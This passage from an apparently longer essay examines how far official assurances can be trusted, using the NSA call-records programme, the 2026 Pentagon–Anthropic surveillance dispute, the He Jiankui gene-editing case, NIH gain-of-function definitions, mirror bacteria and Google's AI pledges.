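The truth came out twelve weeks later, on 5 June, when the *Guardian* published a secret court order that required the telephone company Verizon to hand over its customers' call records every day. The source was Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor who had copied many classified documents. More stories from the leak followed over the next months, as *James Clapper’s testimony one year later* (Contorno, 2014) recounts. Snowden has called Clapper's testimony a breaking point, but he had contacted journalists before the hearing, so it cannot have been what first led him to act.

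### Denial by special definition

Clapper's explanation changed over the following weeks. The day after the *Guardian* story, he said he had meant that the NSA does not "voyeuristically pore through" citizens' emails, according to Reason's *Clapper Denies Lying About NSA Surveillance*. HuffPost reported that he then told NBC he had given the "least untruthful" answer he could, and compared Wyden's question to asking a man when he will stop beating his wife. In the same interview, he compared the records to books in a library. To him, collecting an American's data meant taking the book off the shelf and reading it.

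In his letter of 21 June, Clapper instead called the answer "clearly erroneous" and apologised, as CBS News reported in *Intel chief apologizes for "erroneous" answer on NSA data*. He wrote that he "simply didn't think" of the relevant part of the Patriot Act, according to Truthdig's *James Clapper Says He Forgot About the Patriot Act*. He said he had been thinking of Section 702 of another law, under which the NSA targets foreigners abroad.

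These accounts are hard to reconcile, because someone who had forgotten a programme could not have deliberately chosen the least untruthful answer about it. The Section 702 explanation fits the words "wittingly" and "inadvertently", since the NSA picks up Americans' messages when they write to foreign targets. Reason's *National Intelligence Director Continues to Maximize Untruthfulness About NSA Surveillance* conceded that the answer might be consistent with that kind of collection. But Wyden had asked about any type of data, and had given notice of the question. Prosecutors never charged Clapper, and outsiders cannot know whether he lied or forgot, but the assurance was false either way.

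The library comparison had some basis in official rules. Under a 1982 Pentagon regulation that applied to the NSA, the agency had "collected" electronic data only once it had processed the data into intelligible form, so it could receive and store a great deal before it had officially collected anything. Clapper's answer was not clearly true even under this definition, because the NSA had already organised the telephone records into a searchable database. In August 2013 the Obama administration published a legal defence of the programme that called it "bulk collection". The Pentagon dropped the old definition in 2016, and its intelligence agencies now count information as collected as soon as they receive it.

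In a denial by special definition, the speaker uses a familiar word in a narrower sense than the audience does, so the statement may be true as the speaker means it but false as the audience understands it. Scientists have had similar disputes over which virus experiments count as dangerous. A good way to expose such a denial is to ask the speaker to describe the activity without using the disputed word. Wyden had done this with the word "dossier", but he could not then ask whether telephone companies sent the NSA their customers' records every day, because the question would have revealed the secret.

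### What the oversight board, the courts and Congress did

In findings published in January 2014, the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent agency within the executive branch, concluded that the telephone-records programme had no valid legal basis, according to the law firm Hunton. One reason was that Section 215 covered records relevant to an investigation, while the government was gathering nearly everything in case some of it became relevant later. Another was that the law allowed the FBI, not the NSA, to obtain records. Two of the five members dissented on the legal question.

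The board also found "no instance" in which the programme had directly helped to discover a previously unknown terrorist plot, as quoted by FreeGovInfo, a site run by librarians. The board recommended closing the programme, and its chairman, David Medine, presented the findings to Congress the following month (*Statement of David Medine*, Medine, 2014).

Secrecy had also kept the question out of the ordinary courts. Two weeks before Clapper testified, the Supreme Court had dismissed a challenge to Section 702 because the plaintiffs could not show that the government was monitoring them. After the leak, the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) could show that it was a Verizon customer and that the NSA had the company's records. Two trial judges reached opposite conclusions about the programme in December 2013. In May 2015 a federal appeals court in New York held that Congress had never authorised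 it. In 2020 another federal appeals court, in California, also found that it had been unlawful and said it might have been unconstitutional.

The USA Freedom Act, which Congress passed in June 2015, banned bulk collection under Section 215 and left call records with the telephone companies. The NSA could request records of calls within two steps of a particular number if the secret court approved. The act also required yearly figures on surveillance, let the court hear from outside lawyers, and made the government publish versions of the court's important rulings. These measures made later assurances easier to check.

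The word "bulk" also has a special meaning here, which excludes any request that starts from a specific phone number, however many records it returns. In 2016 the NSA had 42 targets under the new system and received about 151 million call records, including duplicates. In 2018 it announced that it was deleting the records it had gathered since 2015, because companies had sent some that it had no right to receive. It stopped using the system, and the legal authority for it lapsed in March 2020.

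### Total Information Awareness, a project that ended in name

Congress had shut down a surveillance project once before. In 2002 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, set up an office to develop Total Information Awareness, a system meant to search many databases for patterns that might reveal planned terrorist attacks. Its planners discussed data such as travel bookings, purchases and medical records. The public objected strongly. DARPA changed the first word of the name to "Terrorism" in May 2003, and that September Congress ended the project's funding and closed the office.

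The same law exempted certain foreign intelligence tools, which Congress described in a classified annex. In 2006 the journalist Shane Harris reported in *National Journal* that two of the program's main components had moved to a research group at NSA headquarters under new names, Basketball and Topsail. The move was apparently legal, and it does not show that the NSA used the tools on Americans' records. But if someone had asked an official in 2004 whether Total Information Awareness still existed, the official could truthfully have said no. It would have been better to ask what had happened to each piece of software, its staff and its budget.

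Closing Total Information Awareness also did not stop surveillance the public did not know about. The NSA was already gathering telephone records while Congress was debating the project.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

By 2026 the Pentagon wanted AI systems that could analyse large amounts of data. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, since 2024. According to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), Anthropic's terms for military users had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The Pentagon had not treated these terms as a security risk. It had given the company a Top Secret clearance and, in July 2025, an agreement worth up to $200 million.

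In autumn 2025 the Pentagon, which now also calls itself the Department of War, asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" instead. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" terms in every contract for AI services. On 24 February he gave Anthropic three days to agree.

Two days later, the Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, wrote publicly that the military "has no interest in using AI to conduct mass surveillance of ...", and added that such surveillance was illegal. Anthropic replied that the latest contract wording had made "virtually no progress" on preventing it (ClickOrlando, 2026).

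The Pentagon would not promise to refrain from mass surveillance. Its technology chief, Emil Michael, explained the refusal in CBS News' *Pentagon official on Anthropic AI feud*: "At some level, you have to trust your military to do the right thing." In the Pentagon's view, the law already prohibited mass surveillance, so a contract did not need to. Michael also said that the military had to prepare for what China was doing and would not sign away its ability to defend itself to a company. As a compromise, he had offered to acknowledge the existing laws and policies in writing.

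A serious argument for this position is that Congress and the courts answer to the public in ways that a supplier does not, and that a military buying from several AI companies could end up with several sets of private rules. The America First Policy Institute (AFPI), which supported the government in court, argued that no company should have "a private veto over lawful operations". Michael said that in a December 2025 meeting, Anthropic proposed that the Pentagon call the company for permission if it ever needed an exception. That could be unworkable in the middle of an operation.

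Anthropic answered that the law did not prohibit enough. For example, its chief executive wrote in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026) that the government can buy detailed records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. Each record may reveal little, but AI can combine them into a picture of a person's whole life, and can do this for everyone. Amodei thought such surveillance was legal only because the law had not caught up with AI.

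The government does buy such data. In a letter to Wyden that he released in January 2024, the NSA acknowledged buying records of internet traffic within the United States. The Supreme Court ruled in 2018 that police generally need a warrant to demand a person's location history from a telephone company, but agencies have taken the position that the ruling does not apply to data anyone can buy. In March 2026 two civil liberties groups, the ACLU and CDT, asked an appeals court to consider how much data the Pentagon and other agencies gather (ACLU and CDT, 2026). A later brief from the ACLU and others, quoted by MLex (2026), put the word "lawfully" in quotation marks when describing how agencies collect Americans' data in bulk.

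Parnell and Amodei therefore seem to have meant different things by "mass surveillance". If the term covers only what the law prohibits, Parnell's statement leaves the Pentagon free to use AI to analyze purchased data about millions of people. Michael's account of the talks suggests the two sides disagreed about this. According to SecurityWeek, he said Anthropic "didn't want us to bulk-collect public information on people using their AI system". Anthropic disputes parts of his account and says its limits were narrow.

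### What OpenAI's contract prohibits

On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth said he would designate the company a "supply chain risk", a label Congress created for suppliers who might let an adversary sabotage military systems. OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon the same day.

OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) reproduces the main clauses, including one that lets the Pentagon use OpenAI's models "for all lawful purposes". In line with existing law, the first version ruled out "unconstrained monitoring of U.S. persons' private information", but it did not mention data that agencies had bought. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that the two sides agreed on additions after a widespread backlash. OpenAI published them on 2 March, and SiliconANGLE (2026) called the new wording on purchased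 data one of the most important changes.

Under the new text, the system "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance" of Americans. The Pentagon accepts that this rules out "deliberate tracking, surveillance, or monitoring", including with commercially acquired personal data. OpenAI said that the Pentagon's intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, could not use its services without a new agreement. The parties had not formally signed the additions when Axios reported on them on 3 March. The Intercept (2026) argued that OpenAI's changing public account that week raised more doubts than it settled.

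The new clause is much more specific than Parnell's statement and directly addresses Amodei's example. But Tech Policy Press asked what "intentionally" and "deliberate" mean for Americans whose data turn up incidentally in a large dataset. Clapper's "not wittingly" had the same ambiguity. If an analyst searched millions of purchased location records for one foreign suspect, lawyers could disagree about whether that was deliberate surveillance of the Americans in those records. The clause also begins with "consistent with applicable laws", so someone could argue that it prohibits nothing the law allows.

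### Where the dispute stands

Anthropic challenged the Pentagon's measures in two courts. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled on 27 August 2026 that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for criticising its views. She noted that on 4 March, a day after the formal designation, Michael had written to Amodei, "I think we are very close here". That message is hard to reconcile with a belief that the company was a saboteur. But she held that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier.

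The federal appeals court in Washington was considering a designation under a different law. In an April order, reprinted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation of Claude* (2026), its judges said Anthropic's refusal to authorise mass domestic surveillance or lethal autonomous warfare had prompted the designation. On 25 September they upheld the designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the Pentagon "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it doing national security work, as Huamani (2026) reported in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*. Lin had found that Anthropic could not reach or change a model once the Pentagon had it, and that the Pentagon and its cloud providers tested each new model first.

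The Pentagon can therefore go on removing Claude from its systems. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). It argued that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse predicted that it would probably agree to rehear the case (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026). Michael has said that Google, OpenAI and xAI accepted the Pentagon's terms. The lawsuits concern how the government treated a supplier, so even a final ruling is unlikely to show whether Parnell's assurance was true.

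### Intention, law and contract as evidence

A statement of intention is the easiest of these assurances to give. The Pentagon would probably have denied any interest in mass surveillance whether or not some office was planning it, so Parnell's statement is almost no evidence either way. It also covers only what the Pentagon wants now, which a new secretary or a terrorist attack could change.

The Pentagon's refusal of Anthropic's terms is weak evidence that it was planning mass surveillance. An official with such plans would have refused, but so would one who simply objected to a supplier setting rules for the military. Hegseth's order applied to every AI contract, which favours the second explanation. The Pentagon's agreement with OpenAI a few days later is harder to interpret. The Pentagon may never have wanted to carry out such surveillance, or its lawyers may have thought that OpenAI's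 wording would not prevent it.

A legal ban carries more weight than an assurance, since officials who break it risk lawsuits, hearings and sometimes prosecution. But the telephone-records programme ran for years with the approval of a court that interpreted "relevant" in a way the public could not see or challenge. Two appeals courts later concluded that the statute had not allowed the programme, but anyone who inferred from the statute in 2012 that the NSA was not collecting every customer's call records would have been wrong. A ban is good evidence of what an agency is doing only if outsiders can find out how the agency interprets the ban and take it to court.

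A contract can plainly prohibit things that the law allows, which gives an employee who sees a breach something definite to report. But Lin described Anthropic's limit as "purely contractual". The company could not enforce it technically, and it could not read the prompts or directly see how the Pentagon used Claude. If the Pentagon had broken the terms, Anthropic would probably have learned of it from a leak, as the public did with the telephone records. Some technology companies have reviewed a customer's surveillance work after press reports, but such reviews also depend on someone disclosing the work.

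OpenAI says its arrangement is better in this respect. Its models run only in the cloud, behind safety software that OpenAI controls, and engineers with security clearances work alongside the government. OpenAI says this will let it "independently verify" that nobody crosses its limits. It may well catch a crude violation, such as a request to compile files on thousands of named Americans. But a single request to summarise one person's movements would look much the same in a lawful investigation as in mass surveillance, and OpenAI's software would not monitor what analysts did with the results elsewhere.

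OpenAI's cleared engineers would also be in a position similar to Wyden's. If they saw something wrong, they could object inside the Pentagon or urge their company to end the contract, but they could not lawfully tell the public any classified details.

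## Scientists' assurances about their own fields

Scientists who speak for their own field usually know more about it than Meselson, at Harvard, could learn about Sverdlovsk. But they are vouching for people they do not control, and they may not hear about an experiment until it is over.

In 2018 a Chinese biophysicist announced the birth of gene-edited babies, three years after leading researchers had called such an attempt irresponsible. American health officials said in 2021 that they had never funded "gain-of-function" research in Wuhan. Whether that was true depends on how the term is defined. Since 2024 many biologists have agreed that nobody should build mirror bacteria, but the main reason nobody has built one so far is that scientists don't yet know how.

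### The 2015 statement on gene editing

Germline editing changes the DNA of an embryo, egg or sperm, and the changes pass to later generations. By 2015 the tool CRISPR had made gene editing much easier, and that year the scientific academies of the United States, Britain and China held a summit on it in Washington. The organisers' statement, the National Academies' *On Human Gene Editing* (2015), called it "irresponsible to proceed with any clinical use of germline editing" until scientists had resolved the safety problems and society broadly agreed. Laboratories could go on editing embryos for research, as long as nobody used them to start a pregnancy.

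The organisers were saying what scientists ought to do, not claiming that everyone was complying, and they acknowledged that only national governments could regulate the work. Still, an outsider could easily have taken agreement among so many leading researchers as a sign that nobody would attempt the work.

He Jiankui, a biophysicist at a university in Shenzhen, publicly agreed with the consensus at a meeting in California in January 2017, saying that creating gene-edited people before solving the safety problems would be "extremely irresponsible behavior". *The untold story of the 'circle of trust'* (Cohen, 2019), an investigation for the journal *Science*, reports that five weeks later he applied to a hospital ethics committee for permission to create gene-edited people. The first couples met him to discuss taking part that June.

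The husbands in these couples had HIV. Standard sperm washing already prevented them from infecting their children, but He Jiankui wanted to make the children resistant for life by disabling CCR5, a gene for a protein that HIV uses to infect immune cells. One woman gave birth to twin girls in October 2018. He said one twin still had a working copy of the gene and would not be protected.

The news broke on 26 November, the day before a second international summit was due to begin in Hong Kong. A reporter at *MIT Technology Review* had found descriptions of the project that He Jiankui had posted in a Chinese register of clinical trials. He had already been planning to announce the births within a few months. A scientist who did not want credit would have had no reason to register the trial and might have kept it secret for much longer.

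### The colleagues who knew

Ryan Ferrell, a publicist who worked for He Jiankui, later listed about sixty people outside the study who had known or suspected what was going on. Several were prominent scientists:

- Michael Deem of Rice University, who had supervised He Jiankui's doctorate, attended the first meeting with the couples. In 2022 the news site STAT reported that he had regularly received data from the trial, which he denies, according to Williams, in *The US Scientists Who Knew About CRISPRed Babies*.
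- Stephen Quake of Stanford University said that he had advised against the experiment and then urged his former colleague to get proper ethical approval. When he heard in April 2018 that a woman was pregnant, he replied, "Wow, that's quite an achievement!"
- Craig Mello, a Nobel laureate, warned He Jiankui that he was risking the child's health. He also asked not to be "kept in the loop".
- Matthew Porteus of Stanford spent more than half an hour in January 2018 explaining why the plan was wrong. He assumed that he had talked He Jiankui out of it, but the trial was already under way.
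- Pei Duanqing had helped to write the 2015 statement. Two unnamed sources told Cohen that He Jiankui claimed to have informed Pei about the embryos months before the Hong Kong summit, and that Pei had strongly criticised him. Pei declined to discuss it.

Most of these people objected in private, but none alerted the public. Porteus told Xconomy's *JK Told Me He Was Planning This* (2018) that scientists need to trust one another to respect confidences, but conceded that he could have asked a senior colleague for advice without giving a name. Kofler's *Why were scientists silent over gene-edited babies?* (2019) reported that others said they had been unsure what He Jiankui intended. William Hurlbut, a Stanford bioethicist, had hoped to slow him down by staying on good terms with him, and later said that "people weren't clear what to do".

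Francis Collins, then director of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2018) that those who knew had an ethical responsibility to speak up, though not a legal one. Uncertainty is a reasonable excuse for someone who had only heard about an ambition, but a much weaker one for those who learned of the pregnancy in April. They could no longer have prevented that pregnancy, but an earlier warning might have prevented a second volunteer's, which had begun by November.

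Some of the field's leaders did not know what He Jiankui was doing. Jennifer Doudna, a CRISPR pioneer who also sat on the 2015 committee, had invited him to the California meeting and heard his talk. She said she had "no inkling" of his plans, partly because he had published so little on gene editing. If asked in October 2018 whether anyone was making gene-edited babies, she could honestly have said that she knew of nobody.

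### After the announcement

The university said it had known nothing about the project. The hospital named in the ethical approval said that its committee had never met and that the signatures were probably forged. A provincial investigation blamed He Jiankui alone, but published no evidence. According to headlines in The Scientist, a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison, China proposed new rules, and a World Health Organization panel called for a register of human gene-editing research. By September 2023 he was running a laboratory at another Chinese university, according to the encyclopedia article *He Jiankui*.

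Scientists disagree about whether their guidance encouraged He Jiankui. In early 2017 a committee of the US academies said that trials of germline editing "might be permitted" under strict criteria. When a bioethicist asked him about these criteria in Hong Kong, he said he had complied with all of them. Benjamin Hurlbut, a historian and William Hurlbut's son, thinks the field's leaders failed to draw a clear enough line. Members of the committee reply that He Jiankui ignored their conditions, and doubt that a call for a moratorium would have stopped him. They may be right about him, but a rule with conditions lets the person who wants to go ahead decide whether he has met them.

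### Gain-of-function research in Wuhan

In 2014 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) gave EcoHealth Alliance, a New York non-profit, a grant to study coronaviruses in bats. EcoHealth passed about $600,000 of the money to the Wuhan Institute of Virology, according to *Fauci hearing fact-check* (Gounder, 2026). After COVID-19 emerged in Wuhan, American politicians wanted to know whether the grant had paid for "gain-of-function" research, in which scientists give a virus new or stronger abilities.

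On 11 May 2021 Anthony Fauci, who ran the NIH institute that had awarded the grant, told a Senate committee that NIH "has not ever and does not now fund" gain-of-function research at the Wuhan laboratory. Ten days later NIH's deputy director, Lawrence Tabak, gave a more carefully worded denial in a letter to Senator Charles Grassley (NIH, 2021). He wrote that NIH had never approved gain-of-function research on coronaviruses "that would have increased their transmissibility or lethality for humans". He acknowledged that some scientists used the term more broadly.

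That October, Tabak described one of the Wuhan experiments in another letter, to Representative Cathy McMorris Rodgers (NIH, October 2021). Researchers had taken a bat virus called WIV1 and given it the spike protein of a second bat virus, SHC014. The spike is the part that attaches to a cell. They infected mice that carried the human version of the receptor these viruses use, and the mice became sicker than mice infected with ordinary WIV1. Whether this was gain-of-function research depends on the definition:

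| Definition | What it covers | The mouse experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Broad scientific use | Any change that gives an organism a new or stronger ability | Covered, because the altered virus made mice sicker |
| US funding pause, 2014 to 2017 | Work that scientists could reasonably expect to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful to mammals, or better at spreading between them through the air | Arguable, but the pause ended before the 2018–19 grant year, when NIH believes the experiment took place |
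| US regulatory framework of 2017 | Work that scientists could reasonably expect to produce an enhanced virus likely to spread easily among people and make them seriously ill | Not covered, according to NIH, because nobody had shown that these bat viruses infected people |

Tabak testified under oath in May 2024 that whether NIH had funded gain-of-function research in Wuhan depended on the definition, and that for the generic term, "yes, we did" (House Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Pandemic, *Overseeing the Overseers*, 2024). He added that many laboratories do such generic research, and that nobody regulates it because it is harmless. Fauci had told the same investigation that his denial of the funding referred to the "operative definition", meaning the 2017 framework (House Oversight Committee, 2024). In June 2024 he repeated the denial at a public hearing.

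Fauci's defenders can say that an official answering questions about risky research should use the definition in the rules. Under the broad definition, he would have had to say yes about much routine laboratory work, which could also have misled people. The narrow definition came from a White House process and an expert advisory board, not from his institute. The rule also depended on what scientists could expect before an experiment, and NIH called the result in the mice unexpected.

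His critics point out that he gave an unqualified denial to an audience that wanted to know whether American money had helped make viruses more dangerous. In 2016, two NIH staff members had written that EcoHealth's planned experiments "appear to involve research covered under the pause", according to The Intercept (2021). NIH later required EcoHealth to report immediately if a virus grew ten times better than expected, so it had evidently considered that possibility. In 2023, the government's advisory board called the regulatory definition too narrow.

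Scientists who spoke to Kim (2021) for *What's going on with EcoHealth Alliance, the NIH and coronavirus research?* disagreed about whether the experiment counted as high-risk gain-of-function research. Gounder seems right to conclude that Fauci's sweeping wording was open to criticism but does not prove that he knowingly lied. As with the NSA's meaning of "collect", listeners needed to know the definition to understand the denial, though here they could look it up in the public 2017 framework.

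### What NIH could see of the work

Under either definition, NIH was also vouching for a laboratory it did not inspect. Tabak testified that "we just have a window into what we support". NIH relied on reports and publications from EcoHealth, which was supposed to supervise the Wuhan institute.

EcoHealth submitted its final report, which described the sicker mice, in August 2021, about two years late and three months after Fauci and Tabak's denials. NIH then asked for the laboratory notebooks and electronic records but never received them. EcoHealth's president, Peter Daszak, wrote that he had verified one disputed experiment by telephoning the scientist in charge, which Tabak said was not enough. The US health department suspended EcoHealth's funding in May 2024 and later barred it from federal funds for five years. NIH had approved the research plans but had only second-hand knowledge of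 what the laboratory had done.

Deciding what to call the mouse experiment does not settle whether COVID-19 began in a laboratory or in nature. NIH says that the viruses studied under the grant were too distantly related to the pandemic virus to have become it.

The U.S. government has since changed the definition again. Its *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), dated 20 July, bars federal funding for research that "seeks, achieves, or has a substantial risk of achieving" any of seven outcomes, such as making a biological agent more harmful. The word "achieves" means that an unexpected result can now count. But the research must also be capable of causing "significant negative societal consequences", and experts could still disagree about whether a bat virus that sickened mice met that condition. Nine days later, Fauci invoked his constitutional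 right not to incriminate himself and declined to answer dozens of questions before a Senate committee, according to AP's *Fauci repeatedly invokes the Fifth Amendment in a contentious Senate committee hearing* (2026).

### The warning about mirror bacteria

Many biological molecules can exist in left-handed and right-handed forms that are mirror images of each other. All known life makes its DNA from right-handed building blocks and its proteins from left-handed ones. A mirror bacterium would have every such molecule reversed. It could not evolve from existing life, so somebody would have to build it.

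In December 2024, 38 scientists warned against creating mirror bacteria, whose molecules are reversed. In *Confronting risks of mirror life*, Adamala, Agashe and colleagues (2024) argued that immune systems recognise microbes largely by the shapes of their molecules, and might fail to respond to mirror bacteria. The viruses that kill ordinary bacteria could not infect them, and many predators might be unable to eat them. If the bacteria escaped and found enough nutrients, they could spread through many ecosystems and cause lethal infections in people, animals and plants. The group acknowledged that its analysis was uncertain, but concluded that nobody should create mirror organisms without compelling evidence that they were safe.

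Some of these scientists had previously hoped to build mirror cells. Asimov Press' *The Dangers of Mirrored Life* names Kate Adamala and Michael Kay among those who changed their minds. The authors also include recipients of a $3 million grant from the US National Science Foundation in 2019 to "design, construct, and safely deploy synthetic mirror cells". Their change of mind is more credible than a general statement of concern because they gave up an ambition of their own and published reasons that others could check. But they can't commit other scientists to giving up the work.

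Researchers, funders and policymakers have since signed an appeal against creating mirror life unless research shows that it would not pose severe risks. Supporters of the appeal wrote in Think Global Health that "scientific self-restraint is not enough". The American policy of July 2026 goes further by prohibiting federal funding for creating mirror organisms. Banning privately funded work would need further legal action. By September 2026 no government had passed a law against mirror-life research, and scientists disagreed about whether to ban it yet, according to an article on the Chinese site Huxiu (2026).

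The Biological Weapons Convention would forbid a state from building mirror bacteria as weapons, but it has no inspectors to check on a laboratory that said it wanted the bacteria for making medicines.

### Evidence that nobody is building one

The best evidence that nobody has a mirror bacterium is the difficulty of making one. Researchers have estimated that it would take 10 to 30 years and about half a billion dollars, according to The Scientist's *Mirror Microbes Could End All Life on Earth* (2025). Mirror life was still "strictly hypothetical" in July 2026, according to Ireland's *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* (2026). This evidence does not depend on anyone's honesty, but it will weaken as the technology improves.

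It is hard to show that nobody is working towards a mirror cell, which would be built from mirror images of the molecules in ordinary cells. Chemists already make mirror proteins and long strands of mirror DNA, which could be useful in medicines because the body breaks them down slowly. Other scientists are trying to assemble ordinary cells from non-living parts. Adamala and colleagues want both kinds of research to continue, so an inspector who found either in a laboratory would learn very little about the laboratory's aims.

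Purchases might reveal more. Adamala and colleagues suggest monitoring sales of mirror nucleosides and oligonucleotides, the building blocks and short strands of mirror DNA and RNA. A drug project might need a few particular sequences, whereas a mirror bacterium would need a whole genome and a full set of proteins. An order far larger than the buyer's stated purpose required would be suspicious, as Iraq's purchases of growth medium were. But a well-equipped laboratory might make its own supplies, and monitoring would work only if sellers in every country took part.

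The American policy also requires scientists who apply for federal money to state in writing whether their proposals involve prohibited research. A review body may audit up to 25 per cent of the negative answers each year. If a scientist lied in one application a year and an audit always exposed the lie, the chance of discovery at the maximum audit rate would be 25 per cent in one year and about 58 per cent over three. Universities that receive federal money must also report dangerous research that they fund from other sources. The policy only encourages private companies that take no federal money to follow similar procedures, so anyone planning a secret project would have good reason to work at one.

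Scientists may also be able to look for the organisms themselves. Nield (2026), in *Scientists Fear 'Mirror Life' Could End Humanity*, reported in November on a possible way to detect mirror life. Such a test could give warning of an escape, but it could not detect a project that has not yet produced any organisms.

Colleagues are probably the most promising source of early warning, because few people have the necessary skills and they tend to know one another's work. About sixty outsiders knew or suspected what He Jiankui was doing, so the difficulty was getting someone to report it. Scientists who hear about a mirror-life project would need to know whom to tell, and to believe that whoever they told could investigate in the country concerned.

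### The least cautious laboratory

John Glass, a synthetic biologist and one of the 38 authors, has said that "pretty much everyone" thinks creating mirror life is a very bad idea. Such a consensus is useful evidence of the danger, particularly when it includes people who once wanted to do the work. It also makes it harder for a dissenter to find money and collaborators. But one laboratory could be enough to create the organism, and the scientist most likely to try is one who disagrees with the consensus.

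The number of capable laboratories therefore matters a great deal. Suppose that each has a 99.9 per cent chance of not developing the technology over some period, and that they decide independently. The chance that none of them develops it is about 99 per cent if there are ten laboratories, but only about 37 per cent if there are a thousand.

Gene editing in 2017 was closer to the second situation, because CRISPR was widely available and fertility clinics already knew how to handle embryos. Mirror bacteria are still closer to the first, but the same consensus will offer less protection if the techniques become cheaper and more laboratories learn them.

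## Company pledges on weapons and surveillance: Google, Microsoft and others

A chief executive can usually vouch for his own staff more reliably than a scientist can vouch for other laboratories in the field, because he can find out what his staff are building and order them to stop. But companies' assurances have also failed, and for different reasons.

In September 2018 Google's head of search falsely said the company had done only "some exploration" of a censored search engine for China, when about 300 employees had worked on it. Google also promised in 2018 not to build AI for weapons and dropped the promise in 2025, but that does not mean the promise was false when Google made it. In May 2025 Microsoft said it had found no evidence that its technology had harmed people in Gaza, but it could not check this because its privacy rules barred it from reading what the Israeli military stored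 on its servers.

### Google's promise about weapons

In early 2018 Google was supplying the Pentagon with AI to analyse drone footage, under a programme called Project Maven. *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence* (Kelleher, 2018) reports that thousands of employees signed a petition against the work in April and dozens resigned in May. Google gave way and said it would not renew the contract. Days later, on 7 June, it published principles for its AI work (Associated Press, *Google Pledges Not to Use AI for Weapons or Surveillance*).

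Google listed four kinds of AI that it would not "design or deploy":

- technologies likely to cause overall harm
- weapons, and other technologies made mainly to injure people
- surveillance "violating internationally accepted norms"
- AI meant for purposes that conflict with human rights or with generally recognised rules of international law.

Google's principles left it considerable discretion. It would accept a risk of harm if it believed the benefits were substantially greater, and it did not specify which surveillance norms it meant. It would continue to work with armed forces on cybersecurity, training, recruitment, and search and rescue. It called the principles "concrete standards" but said it was willing to adapt its approach.

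In the same document, Google also claimed that it was currently "not developing AI for use in weapons". The Maven contract was still running, so this was true only if software that analyses drone footage does not count as AI for use in weapons. The employees who resigned may well have thought that it did.

*Google drops pledge not to use AI for weapons or surveillance* (Tiku and De Vynck, 2025) cites an archived copy of Google's website that still listed the four exclusions on 30 January 2025. Google removed them on 4 February. In their place, it promised "appropriate human oversight" and efforts to align its work with international law and human rights (Jersey Evening Post, 2025).

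In a blog post explaining the new principles, two senior executives, Demis Hassabis and James Manyika, wrote that the technology had evolved since 2018, according to TRT World's *Google quietly drops its promise to keep AI out of warfare* (2025). They argued that democracies should lead in AI, and that companies and governments with shared values should build AI that "supports national security" (Fortune, 2025). This is a serious argument for helping a democratic country's armed forces, which may face opponents with fewer scruples. It gives less reason to drop the exclusion on surveillance, which covered only surveillance that broke international norms.

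It is hard to tell whether Google kept its promise before withdrawing it. In 2021 Google and Amazon won Nimbus, a contract to supply cloud computing to the Israeli government. Globes' *Microsoft Israel chief leaves amid ethical controversy* reported that both companies had accepted wider use of their technology by Israel's security forces than Microsoft had. But selling general-purpose computing is not clearly the same as designing or deploying a surveillance system, and outsiders cannot see what the customer does with the computing it buys.

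Google made its 2018 promise on weapons and surveillance after employees protested, but nothing outside the company required Google to keep it, and Google could edit its own web page without anyone's consent. An accurate description of the policy in January 2025 would have been out of date within days. Anyone using the promise to predict Google's conduct several years later should have allowed for changes in leadership, the market or the political climate. By 2026, according to the Pentagon's technology chief, Google had accepted the "any lawful use" terms that Anthropic refused.

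### The search engine for China

In 2010 Google closed its censored search engine in China, citing limits on free speech and the hacking of its systems. In spring 2017 it secretly began work on another, an app code-named Dragonfly. The app would block websites and searches about subjects such as human rights, democracy and peaceful protest. The Intercept revealed Dragonfly on 1 August 2018 in *Google Plans to Launch Censored Search Engine in China, Leaked Documents Reveal*, which drew on internal documents and people familiar with the project.

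Google first told reporters that it would not discuss "speculation about future plans". On 16 August its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told a staff meeting that Dragonfly had been "in an exploration stage for quite a while" and that Google was "not close" to launching a search product in China. Most of the staff there had first heard of the project in the news. The Intercept's *Google Executives Misled Staff in Meeting on China Censorship* (2018) reported that only a few hundred of Google's 88,000 employees had known about it, and that the company had told them not to discuss it with colleagues. Even Sergey Brin, one of Google's founders, said he had not known. If that is true, he could have denied the project in good faith had a reporter asked him about it in July.

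On 23 September 2018, Google's head of search, Ben Gomes, told a BBC reporter that "all we've done is some exploration" and that Google had no plans to launch anything. But on 18 July he had told the Dragonfly team that he expected a launch in six to nine months and wanted a version that could be "brought off the shelf and quickly deployed", according to the transcript in The Intercept's *Leaked Transcript of Private Meeting Contradicts Google's Official Story on China* (2018). Google had also shown prototypes to Chinese officials. After the leak, the BBC reporter wrote in *Leak chips away at Google's secrecy on China* that Gomes had perhaps not been "entirely forthcoming".

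Google's statement that it was "not close to launching" was defensible, because it could not launch without Beijing's approval, which it did not have, and Gomes had warned his team against being too definite about dates. Pichai also told staff that he would be open with them as Google got closer to "a plan of record", which suggests that executives used "plan" only for something formally approved, much as the NSA used "collect" in a narrow sense. But "some exploration" is not an accurate description, in any ordinary sense, of more than a year's work by about 300 people, most of them full-time.

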